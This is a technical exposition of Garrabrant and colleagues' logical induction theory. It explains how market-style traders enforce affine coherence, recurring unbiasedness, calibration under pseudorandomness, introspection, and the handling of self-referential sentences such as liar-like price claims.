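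A trader that waits for prices to rise can also go ever deeper into debt, even if every purchase eventually makes a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues address this with a lemma about return on investment. Suppose an efficient program can list traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, where trader k does nothing before day k, and each trader ends up ahead in every consistent world by at least some fixed amount, such as 5 cents, for every share it buys or sells. Then the number of shares that trader k buys and sells must tend to 0 as k grows. So a logical inductor doesn't keep offering guaranteed returns of a fixed size to anyone who can find them efficiently.

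The proof combines all the traders on the list into one trader that keeps a ledger of unfinished investments. This trader removes an investment from the ledger once it has verified that the investment will be profitable in every remaining world. It scales down each new investment so that the unfinished ones never involve more than one share in total. It therefore risks at most a dollar, and its profits would have no limit if the opportunities didn't shrink.

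The scaling works only if the combined trader can calculate the total size of an investment from the prices when the investment begins. For this reason, Garrabrant et al. assign a trader to each day in the proof of persistence, rather than to each sentence. Trader k looks at the first k sentences on day k, buys those that are cheap compared with their limiting prices, and sells them all after their prices have recovered. It makes one round of purchases, so the size of its investment is known from the start. A trader assigned to a single sentence would buy whenever the price dips and sell whenever it recovers, and nobody can tell in advance how many dips there will be.

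### Prices that have to add up

The claims "prg(n) is 0", "prg(n) is 1" and "prg(n) is 2" may each be too hard to settle for large n, but for each n, PA proves that exactly one of them is true. Suppose their prices on day n are 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each for $1.20. It will owe exactly one dollar whichever output prg gives, so it keeps 20 cents. If the prices were 30, 30 and 20 cents, the trader would buy one share of each for 80 cents and receive a dollar.

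The profit is secure only once the deductive process has established that exactly one of the claims is true. Until then, all three are true in some of the remaining worlds, where the trader owes $3 and is down $1.80. The trader therefore waits until its worth is the same in every remaining world before it trades again. If the sum of the prices on day n differed from a dollar by some fixed margin infinitely often, this trader would exploit the market.

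The general result covers any fixed number k of efficiently computable sequences of sentences. If the theory proves for every n that exactly one of the k sentences numbered n is true, then the sum of their prices on day n tends to 1. For three sequences, this is one of the conditions of inductive coherence, which the 2016 paper shows is much weaker than logical induction.

### Affine provability induction

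The same reasoning applies to any relation between sentences that has the form of a linear equation or inequality. Let A_n be a combination of finitely many sentences, such as

A_n = 1 − "prg(n) is 0" − "prg(n) is 1" − "prg(n) is 2".

We find the value of A_n in a world by replacing each true sentence with 1 and each false one with 0, and its price P_n(A_n) by replacing each sentence with its price on day n. The combination above has value 0 in every consistent world, but its price is −20 cents when its sentences are priced at 50, 40 and 30 cents.

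Affine provability induction is the result that if A_n has a value of at least b in every consistent world, for every n, then its price P_n(A_n) is at least b in the limit. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least", and if the value always equals b, the price converges to b. "Affine" refers to sums with a constant term, like the 1 in the example. Provability induction for single sentences is the case where A_n is φ_n and b is 1.

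An efficient program must be able to write down the combinations, though their coefficients may vary from day to day and may depend continuously on the prices so far. The absolute values of the coefficients in each A_n, including the constant, must also add up to no more than some fixed bound. Without this bound, a coefficient of n on day n could turn a pricing error of 1/n into an error of a whole dollar every day, even though the pricing error tends to 0.

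An implication is one such inequality. Suppose that whenever a second program, helper(n), returns an error, prg(n) is 0. Let A_n be "prg(n) is 0" minus "helper(n) returns an error". Its value is never negative in a consistent world, because the second sentence can't be true while the first is false. So its price on day n can't stay below zero by a fixed margin. If "helper(n) returns an error" costs 60 cents and "prg(n) is 0" costs 50, a trader can sell the error sentence, buy "prg(n) is 0" and keep at least the 10-cent difference once the implication is established.

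### Affine coherence

A further theorem, affine coherence, connects three things: the values of A_n in the consistent worlds, its value under the limiting beliefs P_∞, and its price on day n. It applies to the same combinations and has two parts:

lim inf (lowest value of A_n in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P_∞(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_n(A_n),

lim sup P_n(A_n) ≤ lim sup P_∞(A_n) ≤ lim sup (highest value of A_n in any consistent world).

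In words, the four inequalities are as follows.

- The limiting beliefs respect any floor that logic sets. If A_n is at least b in every consistent world, P_∞(A_n) is at least b too, because P_∞ is a weighted mixture of those worlds.
- The prices on day n respect any floor that the limiting beliefs set, apart from an error that tends to 0.
- The prices on day n respect any ceiling that the limiting beliefs set, again apart from an error that tends to 0.
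- The limiting beliefs respect any ceiling that logic sets.

The inequalities between the limiting beliefs and the prices on day n follow from preemptive learning, which also holds for combinations. The price of A_n converges to P_∞(A_n), so its highest price from day n onwards is at least P_∞(A_n). By preemptive learning, these highest prices have the same long-run floor as the prices on day n, so that floor is at least the long-run floor of P_∞(A_n). The argument for ceilings is the same, with "lowest" in place of "highest" and "at most" in place of "at least".

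Affine coherence gives tighter bounds than affine provability induction when the limiting beliefs narrow down a value that logic leaves open. For example, an efficient program could print increasingly roundabout restatements of "PA is consistent", each provably equivalent to the original, but by longer and longer proofs. Logic alone allows each restatement to be true in some worlds and false in others, so it only bounds the price between $0 and $1. But equivalent sentences have the same limiting price. If that price is 70 cents, affine coherence implies that the nth restatement's price on day n also tends to 70 cents, even though nobody will have found the proof of equivalence by then.

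### Respecting constraints without knowing the answers

A reasoner with limited time can respect the relations between claims without knowing which claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with seven efficiently computable sequences of sentences. For every n, exactly three of the seven nth sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which. On day n, the prices of these seven sentences add up to close to $3, and they continue to do so afterwards because persistence holds for combinations too. If the deductive process refutes one of the seven, its price falls to zero and the combined price of the other six must rise to make up the difference. If another turns out to follow from a sentence with a high price, its price rises and some of the others have to fall.

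The trader that sells three shares for $1.20 does not have to predict what prg will output. The deductive process provides no explanations. If we numbered the basic sentences of arithmetic, the algorithm would receive only reports such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". The prices combine small corrections from many traders, none of which covers the whole subject.

This partly answers the question Hacking's rule left open, because a logical inductor's prices become consistent with implications long before their proofs are found, provided the implications belong to a pattern that an efficient program can generate.

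Prices can satisfy a constraint and still be inaccurate. Prices of a dollar, zero and zero for the three outputs of prg add up to a dollar every day, even if prg nearly always outputs 2. In the example of seven sentences, a reasoner could be certain of the wrong three. Ruling out such prices requires statistical guarantees, which relate a reasoner's probabilities to how often the claims turn out to be true.

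### Patterns no program can write down, and single conjectures

Provability induction needs the requirement that a program can write the sentences down efficiently. Let c(n) be the actual output of prg on input n, and consider the sentences "prg(1) is c(1)", "prg(2) is c(2)" and so on, with the digits 0, 1 or 2 filled in. Each sentence is a short theorem, but to write down the nth one, a program has to compute prg's output on input n, which may take far longer than polynomial time. If there is no shortcut, provability induction doesn't apply to this sequence. If it did, the reasoner would come to know prg's outputs on day n without running prg, and no computable method can achieve that for every program, however slow.

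The guarantees also concern infinite sequences, so they imply nothing about the price of a single conjecture on a particular day. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is a theorem of PA. Repeating it forever gives an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, but provability induction then guarantees only that its price tends to a dollar, which already follows from coherence in the limit. Inserting it as the 1,000th sentence in some other sequence of theorems doesn't help, because the number N after which the prices must be accurate may be larger than 1,000. Provability induction doesn't specify N, so it leaves open how long learning takes.

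But a claim usually belongs to many patterns at once. Garrabrant and his co-authors give the example of the claim that some program outputs 17 on input 32. It belongs to the sequence of claims that the program outputs 17 on input n, and to the sequence of claims that it outputs n on input 32. It also forms a pair with the claim that the output on input 32 is something else, and the prices of the two should add up to a dollar. Each pattern restricts the prices of the claims that come late enough in it. A reasoner can hope that the claim she cares about comes late enough in several patterns, but the theorems don't establish whether it does.

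## Calibration, bias and statistical guesses

A reasoner whose prices respect every logical relation can still be certain of the wrong answers. Calibration is the usual standard for checking her prices against how often claims turn out to be true. She is calibrated if about 80% of the claims she assigns a probability of 80% are true, as are about 30% of those she assigns 30%, and so on.

### Why calibration is a weak standard

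Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), explains how to test a weather forecaster for calibration. The tester takes the days on which the forecaster gave rain a probability close to 30% and works out how often it rained, then does the same for other probabilities and plots the results against the forecasts. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Dawid reports that experienced forecasters mostly do well on this test.

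But a forecaster who knew only the long-run rate of rain and announced it every day would also be calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate this problem using the example of a place where it rains every other day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Yes | No | Yes | No | |
| First forecaster | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

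Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the first is useful. The last column is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. It is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far each forecast is from the rate of rain on the days with that forecast, and a refinement score, which measures how much the weather still varies among those days. All of the second forecaster's error comes from the refinement score.

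A reasoner can improve her calibration by making her prices worse. Suppose she prices 100 claims at 80 cents and only 60 of them are true. She also knows 100 theorems, which she should price at a dollar. If she prices them at 80 cents instead, 160 of the 200 claims at that price are true, and her calibration is perfect. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this kind of cheating as a reason to require more than calibration.

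### Measuring bias

We can catch the cheat by checking the two halves of her 80% group separately. The theorems are priced 20 cents too low and the other claims 20 cents too high. Unbiasedness means passing this check on every part of a sequence that an efficient rule can pick out.

Such a rule is called a weighting. It gives the nth sentence a weight w_n between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity, so that there are always more sentences to test. A program must be able to write down the weights efficiently, as formulas that depend continuously on the prices so far. For example, one weighting gives 1 to the even-numbered sentences and 0 to the others. Another gives 1 to sentences priced between 76 and 84 cents and 0 to those priced below 75 or above 85, and the weight changes continuously between those prices.

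Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, and let T_n be 1 if φ_n is a theorem and 0 if the theory refutes it. The bias after n days is the weighted average of the pricing errors:

bias = [w₁(P₁(φ₁) − T₁) + ... + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − T_n)] / (w₁ + ... + w_n).

If the sentences that a weighting picks out cost 70 cents on average and 60% of them are true, the bias is 10 cents.

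### Clusters that depend on a single digit

Garrabrant and colleagues show why we shouldn't expect a good reasoner's bias always to tend to 0. They use a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all equivalent to the claim that a particular digit of π is even. The digits are too remote for anyone to calculate in time, so a sensible reasoner assigns every sentence a probability of 50%. Suppose the digits turn out as follows.

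| Cluster | Number of sentences | Digit | True sentences so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Even | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | Odd | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | Even | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | Even | 99% |
| 5 | 10,000 | Odd | 10% |
| 6 | 100,000 | Even | 91% |

Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so at the end of a cluster the share of true sentences is always above 90% or below 10%. The reasoner looks calibrated only while the share passes through 50%. In cluster 5, the share is within 5 percentage points of 50% for only about 445 of the 10,000 sentences. She therefore looks badly calibrated nearly all the time, even though 50 cents was the right price for every sentence.

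Checking conditional probabilities to allow for the correlations can still leave a large error in a sentence's unconditional probability, which is usually what the reasoner wants to know. For example, one could check the probability of the 500th sentence given the truth values of the first 499. There are 2⁴⁹⁹ ways to assign those values, and small errors in so many conditional probabilities can add up.

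Comparing total errors doesn't help either. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study a version with fair coin tosses instead of digits. A forecaster who always says 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. A gambler who always says 100% would have an average squared error of 0.90 after cluster 5 in the table, but only 0.09 after cluster 6. Although 50% is the best possible forecast, the gambler repeatedly has a lower average error. If a second gambler always says 0%, no forecaster can match both gamblers in the long run, because she would have to lean towards the right answer on every toss.

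Giving less weight to later predictions would even out these clusters, but not clusters that grow much faster. Their algorithm avoids the problem by scoring only predictions far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction. In the table, this means counting at most one sentence from each cluster.

### Bias that keeps returning to zero

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker result for logical inductors, called recurring unbiasedness, that holds for every weighting and every efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences. The bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0.

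Recurring calibration follows from this when the weighting picks out the sentences priced between two values a and b, with ramps at the edges. If the weights add up to infinity and the proportion of true sentences in this group converges, its limit is between a and b. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some fixed value between a and b infinitely often.

To prove recurring unbiasedness, suppose that after some day the bias always stays below −10 cents, meaning the sentences are underpriced on average. For each k, let trader k start on day k and buy a small fraction of a share of each sentence, in proportion to its weight, until it has bought one share in total. Traders that start later buy smaller fractions, so that they buy over a long enough period for their sentences to be underpriced on average. Each trader that starts late enough ends up at least 5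 cents ahead. But traders can't keep getting guaranteed returns of a fixed size from a logical inductor, so the bias can't stay below −10 cents. The same argument works for any margin and for prices that are too high.

The bias therefore can't settle on either side of 0. As the total weight grows, each new sentence changes the bias by less and less, so a bias that keeps crossing 0 must pass very close to it each time.

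In the clusters example, the bias of a constant price of 50 cents still keeps swinging from below −40 cents to above +40 cents and back. A constant price of 30 cents would also pass the test on the whole sequence, because the share of true sentences passes through 30% on every swing too. We need a different weighting to show that 30 cents is a bad price.

### Why prompt feedback makes the bias converge

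If the reasoner can learn how each weighted sentence turned out before she prices the next one, her bias does converge to 0. This result is called unbiasedness from feedback. It uses a deferral function f, which sends each number n to a later day f(n) and which a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). There are three conditions:

- f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on are in increasing order;
- the weighting gives no weight to sentences on any other days;
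- a program can work out whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in at most about f(n+1) steps, up to a constant factor.

If it takes a million steps to settle the sentence for day 12, the next sentence with any weight must come on about day one million or later. A weighting for the clusters can meet these conditions by giving weight to one sentence from each of infinitely many clusters, with very large gaps between those clusters. If half of the corresponding digits are even in the long run, the average price of these sentences must tend to 50 cents, which rules out a constant price of 30 cents.

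The trader behind this theorem starts with an imaginary dollar and always bets a fixed fraction of its current wealth. Suppose a share in each sentence costs 50 cents and the trader buys a tenth of a share for every dollar it has. By the next chosen day, the trader has had time to calculate whether the sentence is true, and the market price is close to the correct value by affine provability induction, so the trader can sell. Its wealth rises by about 5% if the sentence was true and falls by about 5% if it was false. If 80 out of 100 sentences are true, its dollar grows to about $18. If only 50 are true, it loses about 12 cents.

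This trader can never lose more than its dollar. Its winnings have no limit if the bias is below 0 by a fixed margin infinitely often, even if the bias recovers in between. The trader may lose most of its money between peaks, but the peaks keep getting higher, which is enough to exploit the market. A similar trader sells when prices are too high. With feedback, a logical inductor's bias therefore can't keep moving away from 0 by a fixed margin.

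Without feedback, the trader can't adjust its bets to its wealth. Cluster 10 contains a billion sentences. If the trader bought a tenth of a share of each at 50 cents a share, it would stake $50 million on a single digit before it learned anything.

### Earlier theories of calibration

Dawid's forecaster also gets feedback, since he learns each day whether it rained before he makes his next forecast. His probabilities are coherent. Suppose we choose test days by any rule that decides whether to include a day using only what he knows the day before. Dawid proves that the forecaster must be certain that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between his average forecast on those days and the proportion of them that are rainy will tend to 0.

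Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider a coherent forecaster who gets no feedback. If he regards some events as exchangeable, meaning that his probabilities don't depend on their order, he expects to be calibrated on them only if he also regards them as independent. The sentences in cluster 10 are exchangeable, but he knows that either all of them are true or none are. If he gives each of them 50%, he can be sure that he will look badly calibrated on that cluster.

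Dawid thought his theorem was a problem for the theory of coherence. If 80% of daily temperatures are above a forecaster's median estimates, he should presumably start to doubt his methods. But a coherent forecaster was certain from the start that he would be calibrated, so he has to dismiss the evidence, and correcting his forecasts in response would be incoherent. He may well be wrong to be so certain, since Oakes (1985) shows that for any such forecaster, some possible sequence of weather would make him miscalibrated.

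The theorems about logical inductors concern how often sentences are actually true, which makes them more like Foster and Vohra's results in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Foster and Vohra study a game in which Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes and a forecaster chooses a method of forecasting. For any method that doesn't randomise, some sequence leaves the forecaster miscalibrated. Foster and Vohra show that by randomising she can bring her forecasts as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the sequence. Foster and Hart note that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise, because she can pass without knowing anything about what she is forecasting.

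A logical inductor doesn't randomise. As in defensive forecasting, it doesn't need to, because the tests are continuous.

### Sequences that look random to the reasoner

Unbiasedness is a property of averages, but someone who asks about a digit of π wants a good price for that particular claim. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result about individual prices for sequences in which no efficient rule can find a pattern beyond the overall frequency of truth. They call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to p for every weighting.

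This definition is relative to a reasoner because the weightings can use her prices. The digits of π are not random, but they may look random to someone who doesn't have time to calculate them. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had wanted a definition of this kind for their own problem. In the standard theory, a sequence is random if it passes every computable test that coin tosses would pass with probability 1. No computable sequence is random in this sense, and the three researchers knew of no satisfactory version of the definition for tests with limited computing time.

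By the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, if φ₁, φ₂, ... is efficiently computable and pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p. Suppose p is 10%, but infinitely many of the sentences cost less than 6 cents on their day. A trader can buy these cheap sentences while never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled sentences. Its purchases form a weighting because it calculates them efficiently and continuously from the prices, so about 10% of its shares pay a dollar in the long run. By the time 10,000 shares have been settled, it has spent at most $600 on them and received about $1,000. Any early losses are limited because the proportion of true sentences converges, so the trader exploits the market.

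### Varied frequencies

The clusters are not pseudorandom in this sense, because the share of true sentences in the whole sequence never converges. The theorem on varied pseudorandom frequencies covers them by using fewer weightings as tests. Given a deferral function f, a weighting is f-patient if some constant C bounds its total weight from day n to day f(n) for every n. If the answer to φ_n has arrived by day f(n), a patient weighting can put only limited weight on predictions the reasoner makes while waiting for it.

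The frequency can also vary from sentence to sentence. For example, the sentences could alternate between "this digit is a 7" and "this digit is even", with probabilities of 10% and 50%. Let p₁, p₂, ... be probabilities that an efficient program can write down, possibly as continuous formulas in the prices. If, for some deferral function f, the weighted average of p_n − T_n tends to 0 for every f-patient weighting, then P_n(φ_n) − p_n tends to 0. If the weighted average of T_n − p_n is instead only known to be at least 0 in the limit for every such weighting, then P_n(φ_n) is at least p_n in the limit. The same holds with "at most" in both places.

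In the clusters example, a patient weighting gives each cluster a limited total weight, however many sentences it contains. The weighted proportion of true sentences is then an average over many different digits. If no efficient rule can predict whether these digits are even, the proportion tends to 50%, and so does the price of the nth sentence on day n.

The algorithm of Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor can also handle such clusters, but they had no reason to expect that its probabilities for a claim and its negation would add up to about 1. A logical inductor's prices do add up this way, and they also match the frequencies.

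### The remote digits of π

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies formalizes the 10% answer for a distant digit of π, provided the digit is remote enough. A program can calculate the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n tends to a dollar when the claim is true and to 0 when it is false. But "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" is still easy to write down, while known methods of checking it take time exponential in n. Garrabrant and colleagues use far more remote digits.

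If these claims are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, their prices on day n tend to 10 cents. The same applies to the other nine possible values of the digit. Once the deductive process has settled a claim, its price goes to 0 or to a dollar.

Nobody has proved that the claims are pseudorandom. Even a proof that all ten digits occur equally often in π would not be enough, because the theorem requires the right frequency among the digits in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and in every part of that list that a weighting can pick out.

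If the assumption is false, 10 cents may be the wrong price. Suppose an efficient rule picks out positions where 20% of the digits are 7s, and no efficient rule finds any further pattern there or elsewhere. By the varied theorem, the prices for those positions then tend to 20 cents, even if no mathematician ever discovers the rule. The theorem doesn't give a price for any single digit. The 100th claim in the sequence is about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, and the prices may not come close to 10 cents until much later.

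### Calibration and accuracy

A reasoner who gives each of these claims a probability of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09 if 10% of them are true. Someone who knew the digits would have an error of 0. Both are calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't measure how much a reasoner knows.

The theorems about weightings require more than calibration, because prices must also reflect information that an efficient program can use. Suppose prg(n) is 2 for 60% of inputs, and a quick program, helper, outputs 17 on half of the inputs. When helper(n) is 17, prg(n) is 2 in 90% of cases, and otherwise in 30%. A constant price of 60 cents for "prg(n) is 2" is calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.24. But a weighting can pick out the inputs where helper(n) is 17, and the 60-cent price is 30 cents too low there. If no efficient rule finds any further pattern, a logical inductor's prices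 tend to 90 cents for those inputs and 30 cents for the rest, which reduces the error to 0.15.

If helper is too slow to run by day n and there is no shortcut, no weighting can use its output. The prices may then stay near 60 cents, even though a longer calculation would produce the information needed to improve them.

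## Beliefs about its own present beliefs

The algorithm that calculates a logical inductor's prices is a program, like prg or helper, so its outputs are mathematical facts. The reasoner can therefore assign probabilities to claims about her own probabilities, including claims designed to cause her to make mistakes.

### How a sentence can refer to prices

From here on, the theory must be able to represent computable functions, as PA can. This means that every program that always finishes has a formula relating its inputs to its outputs, and the theory proves the correct output for each input. The formula for the program that calculates the prices lets the theory express sentences such as "P₁₀₀(φ) > 0.7". Like the claims about prg, this sentence is decidable and easy to write down, but its proof has to follow the whole calculation of the price, so the deductive process may not reach it until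 long after day 100. The reasoner also can't look up the price of φ before pricing this sentence, because she sets both prices on the same day.

Gödel's diagonal lemma, the method behind the sentences S, G(n) and χ in earlier sections, lets a sentence refer to its own price. Each formula has a code number, so arithmetical statements can be about formulas. Let F be any property of sentences that can be expressed in arithmetic, such as "costs less than 80 cents on day 100".

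1. Let A(x) be the formula "inserting the number x into the formula with code number x gives a sentence with property F".
2. Let G be the sentence we get by inserting A's own code number into A.
3. G then amounts to the claim that inserting A's code number into A gives a sentence with property F. That sentence is G itself, so the theory proves that G is true exactly when G has property F.

### The introspection theorem

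It is hard to say whether the reasoner has the right belief about a single claim such as "P₁₀₀(φ) > 0.7", because she may not yet have learned how such claims relate to her prices. As with other patterns, the guarantee is about sequences. Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let ψ_n be the claim "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n". The bounds a_n and b_n can be fixed numbers or continuous formulas in the prices. According to the introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, for any efficiently computable margins δ_n > 0 that tend to 0, there are errors ε_n > 0 that also tend to 0, such that for every n:

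- if P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is below a_n − δ_n or above b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

For example, suppose the bounds are 60 and 80 cents and the margin on day n is 1 cent.

| Price of φ_n | Price of "φ_n costs between 60 and 80 cents today" |
|---|---|
| 70 cents | More than 1 − ε_n |
| 79.5 cents | No guarantee |
| 80.5 cents | No guarantee |
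| 85 cents | Less than ε_n |

The reasoner may be wrong about its own price when that price is very close to a bound. We choose the margins, so we can make this range shrink as fast as we like, but the theorem gives no rate at which the errors shrink.

Unlike the deductive process, the trader used to prove the theorem can react to the price of φ_n without running the program that produced it, because its order is a formula in the day's prices. The trader buys ψ_n when the price of φ_n is clearly between the bounds, and it reduces its order to zero along a ramp of width δ_n as that price approaches a bound. It therefore buys ψ_n only when ψ_n is a theorem. If r_n is the size of the order, the combination r_n × (1 − ψ_n) has value 0 in every consistent world, so by affine provability induction its price tends to 0. On days when r_n is 1, the price of ψ_n must then be close to a dollar. A similar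 trader sells ψ_n when the price of φ_n is clearly outside the bounds.

This theorem gives one precise version of the principle that a reasoner who knows something should know that she knows it. If φ_n costs clearly more than 95 cents, the price of the claim ψ_n, "φ_n costs more than 95 cents today", tends to a dollar. The claims ψ_n also form an efficiently computable sequence, so the theorem applies to them too. The reasoner therefore comes to know that she knows, and so on for any fixed number of levels.

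### The liar and the probability predicate of 2013

Accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs seem to lead to the liar paradox. Suppose a theory's language had a predicate True, and the theory proved "True(φ) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma would give a sentence G equivalent to "not True(G)", so G would be true exactly when it was false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, Tarski concluded that truth for a language can be defined only in an essentially stronger language.

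Another response is to treat sentences like G as neither true nor false. Saul Kripke developed this approach, and *How to express self-referential probability* extends it to probability. In its semantics, we may be able to affirm only that a sentence's probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász objected that a language with undefined truth values has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many useful statements involving self-reference become undefined along with the paradoxes. They proposed that a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate could still contain its own probability function.

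*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* goes through their argument. They add a symbol Pr to the language of a theory such as ZFC and look for a coherent probability function that the symbol describes correctly. Ideally, for all fractions a and b and every sentence φ,

a < Pr(φ) < b if and only if Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent function meets this condition. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If Pr(G) is below 1, the condition makes the reasoner certain of "Pr(G) < 1" and therefore of G, so Pr(G) = 1. If Pr(G) is 1, she is certain of "Pr(G) < 1", and the condition then implies that Pr(G) is below 1.

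Christiano and his co-authors keep only half of the condition: if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1. The first half of the argument still works, so Pr(G) = 1, but the second half no longer does. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is below 1, which is false. She is also certain that it is above every fraction less than 1, such as 0.999. As far as she can tell, Pr(G) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, an amount smaller than any positive fraction.

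If G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.8" instead, its probability has to be 0.8. A lower value would make the reasoner certain of G, and a higher one would make her certain that G is false. She is certain that Pr(G) is between 0.7999 and 0.8001, but 80% confident that it is below 0.8.

The proof that such functions exist starts with the coherent functions that give probability 1 to every theorem. It assigns to each such function P the set of those that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b" about P. Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that send each point to a set of points, then yields a function that belongs to its own set and so describes itself correctly, up to an infinitesimal.

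The proof gives no way to calculate the function, which must assign probability 1 to every theorem because it is coherent. The function also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the weaker condition, because that would lead to a contradiction. Even so, Christiano and his co-authors conclude that tolerating an infinitesimal error is enough to overcome the liar paradox. They see Tarski's result as, in a sense, a by-product of insisting on complete certainty, which requires unlimited precision.

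### A claim that is true when its price is below 80 cents

Logical inductors face a similar paradox. For each n, let χ_n be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8". Any price clearly above or below 80 cents gives traders an opportunity to profit.

| Price of χ_n on day n | χ_n is | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | True | Buy | 30 cents |
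| 79 cents | True | Buy | 21 cents |
| 81 cents | False | Sell | 81 cents |
| 90 cents | False | Sell | 90 cents |

Suppose the price is 79 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader that buys one share at a time and waits for each proof before buying again, as in provability induction, gains at least 21 cents on every share and risks less than a dollar. If the price is 81 cents or more on infinitely many days, another trader can sell shares in the same way. The same argument works for any other margin, so P_n(χ_n) tends to 0.8.

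The table also shows that the profit doesn't shrink to zero as the price nears 80 cents. A trader that knew the price was a millionth of a cent too low could still gain 20 cents a share. A continuous order can't jump from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, but it can change very steeply. Garrabrant and his co-authors use a ramp that is 1/n dollars wide on day n, and a ramp of 2⁻ⁿ dollars would also be easy to write down. So from some day onwards, the price is always within 2⁻ⁿ dollars of 80 cents.

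But the price can't stay at exactly 80 cents, because every χ_n would then be false, and a trader could sell one share at a time for 80 cents and never owe anything. The price therefore has to fall slightly below 80 cents on some days and not on others, in a way that no efficient trader can profitably predict.

By recurring unbiasedness, the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, ..., χ_n comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, though the theorem doesn't show that it converges. But we can choose days far enough apart that a program has time to recalculate each price before the next chosen day. Unbiasedness from feedback then applies, so the proportion of true sentences on those days converges to 80%.

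Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a friend who has a precise brain scanner. She asks how likely you think it is that, at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true or that it is false, your confidence makes you wrong. The best you can do is stay so close to 80% that you don't know which side of it the scanner will report.

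Both the 2013 function and a logical inductor avoid paradox because they can't compare a probability with a threshold with perfect precision. In the 2013 system, the imprecision is infinitesimal and permanent, since the reasoner has nothing further to learn. In a logical inductor, the imprecision has a positive width on each day, and doubt about a particular χ_n is temporary. Once the deductive process has worked out the price from day n, the price of χ_n goes to a dollar or to zero. This later change creates no paradox because χ_n refers only to the price on day n. Unlike the 2013 function, a logical inductor is computable, but it may price any finite number of these sentences badly before it learns how they work.

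### Claims that make themselves true

We can reverse the inequality to get sentences that are true exactly when their assigned probability is high. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers sentences of this kind, "This sentence is [probably] true", in the 2013 system. For a logical inductor, let τ_n be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "P_n(τ_n) > 0.5".

If τ_n costs 90 cents on day n, it is true, and buyers gain 10 cents a share. If it costs 10 cents, it is false, and sellers gain 10 cents a share. For large n, the price therefore can't stay at either of these values, but it can be close to any of three others:

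- **A dollar:** τ_n is true, so buyers gain almost nothing.
- **Zero:** τ_n is false, so sellers gain almost nothing.
- **50 cents:** the price is so close to the threshold that continuous traders can't tell which side it is on.

The criterion doesn't determine which of these values the prices take. One logical inductor may price the sentences near a dollar and another near zero, and both sets of prices will be accurate. The prices of successive sentences don't have to converge either, because each τ_n is a separate claim. An inductor may price τ_n high for even n and low for odd n.

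The price near 50 cents looks unstable because traders who noticed a small rise would want to buy. MarketMaker can still stop there because it searches for prices at which the combined order can make almost no profit, rather than moving prices up and down in response to trades.

The 2016 algorithm gives each τ_n a definite price, but that price depends on implementation details, such as the weights that TradingFirm assigns to different traders. For self-fulfilling claims, these details can affect the truth of the claim as well as its price. They matter less for claims about digits of π, whose truth doesn't depend on the reasoner's prices.

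### Expectations of uncertain numbers

So far, the reasoner's beliefs have been about sentences, but she may also want to estimate a number, such as the output of a long calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that provably defines exactly one number. For example, "x² = 9 and x > 0" defines the number 3. Another formula defines a number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, they consider only variables whose values provably lie between 0 and 1.

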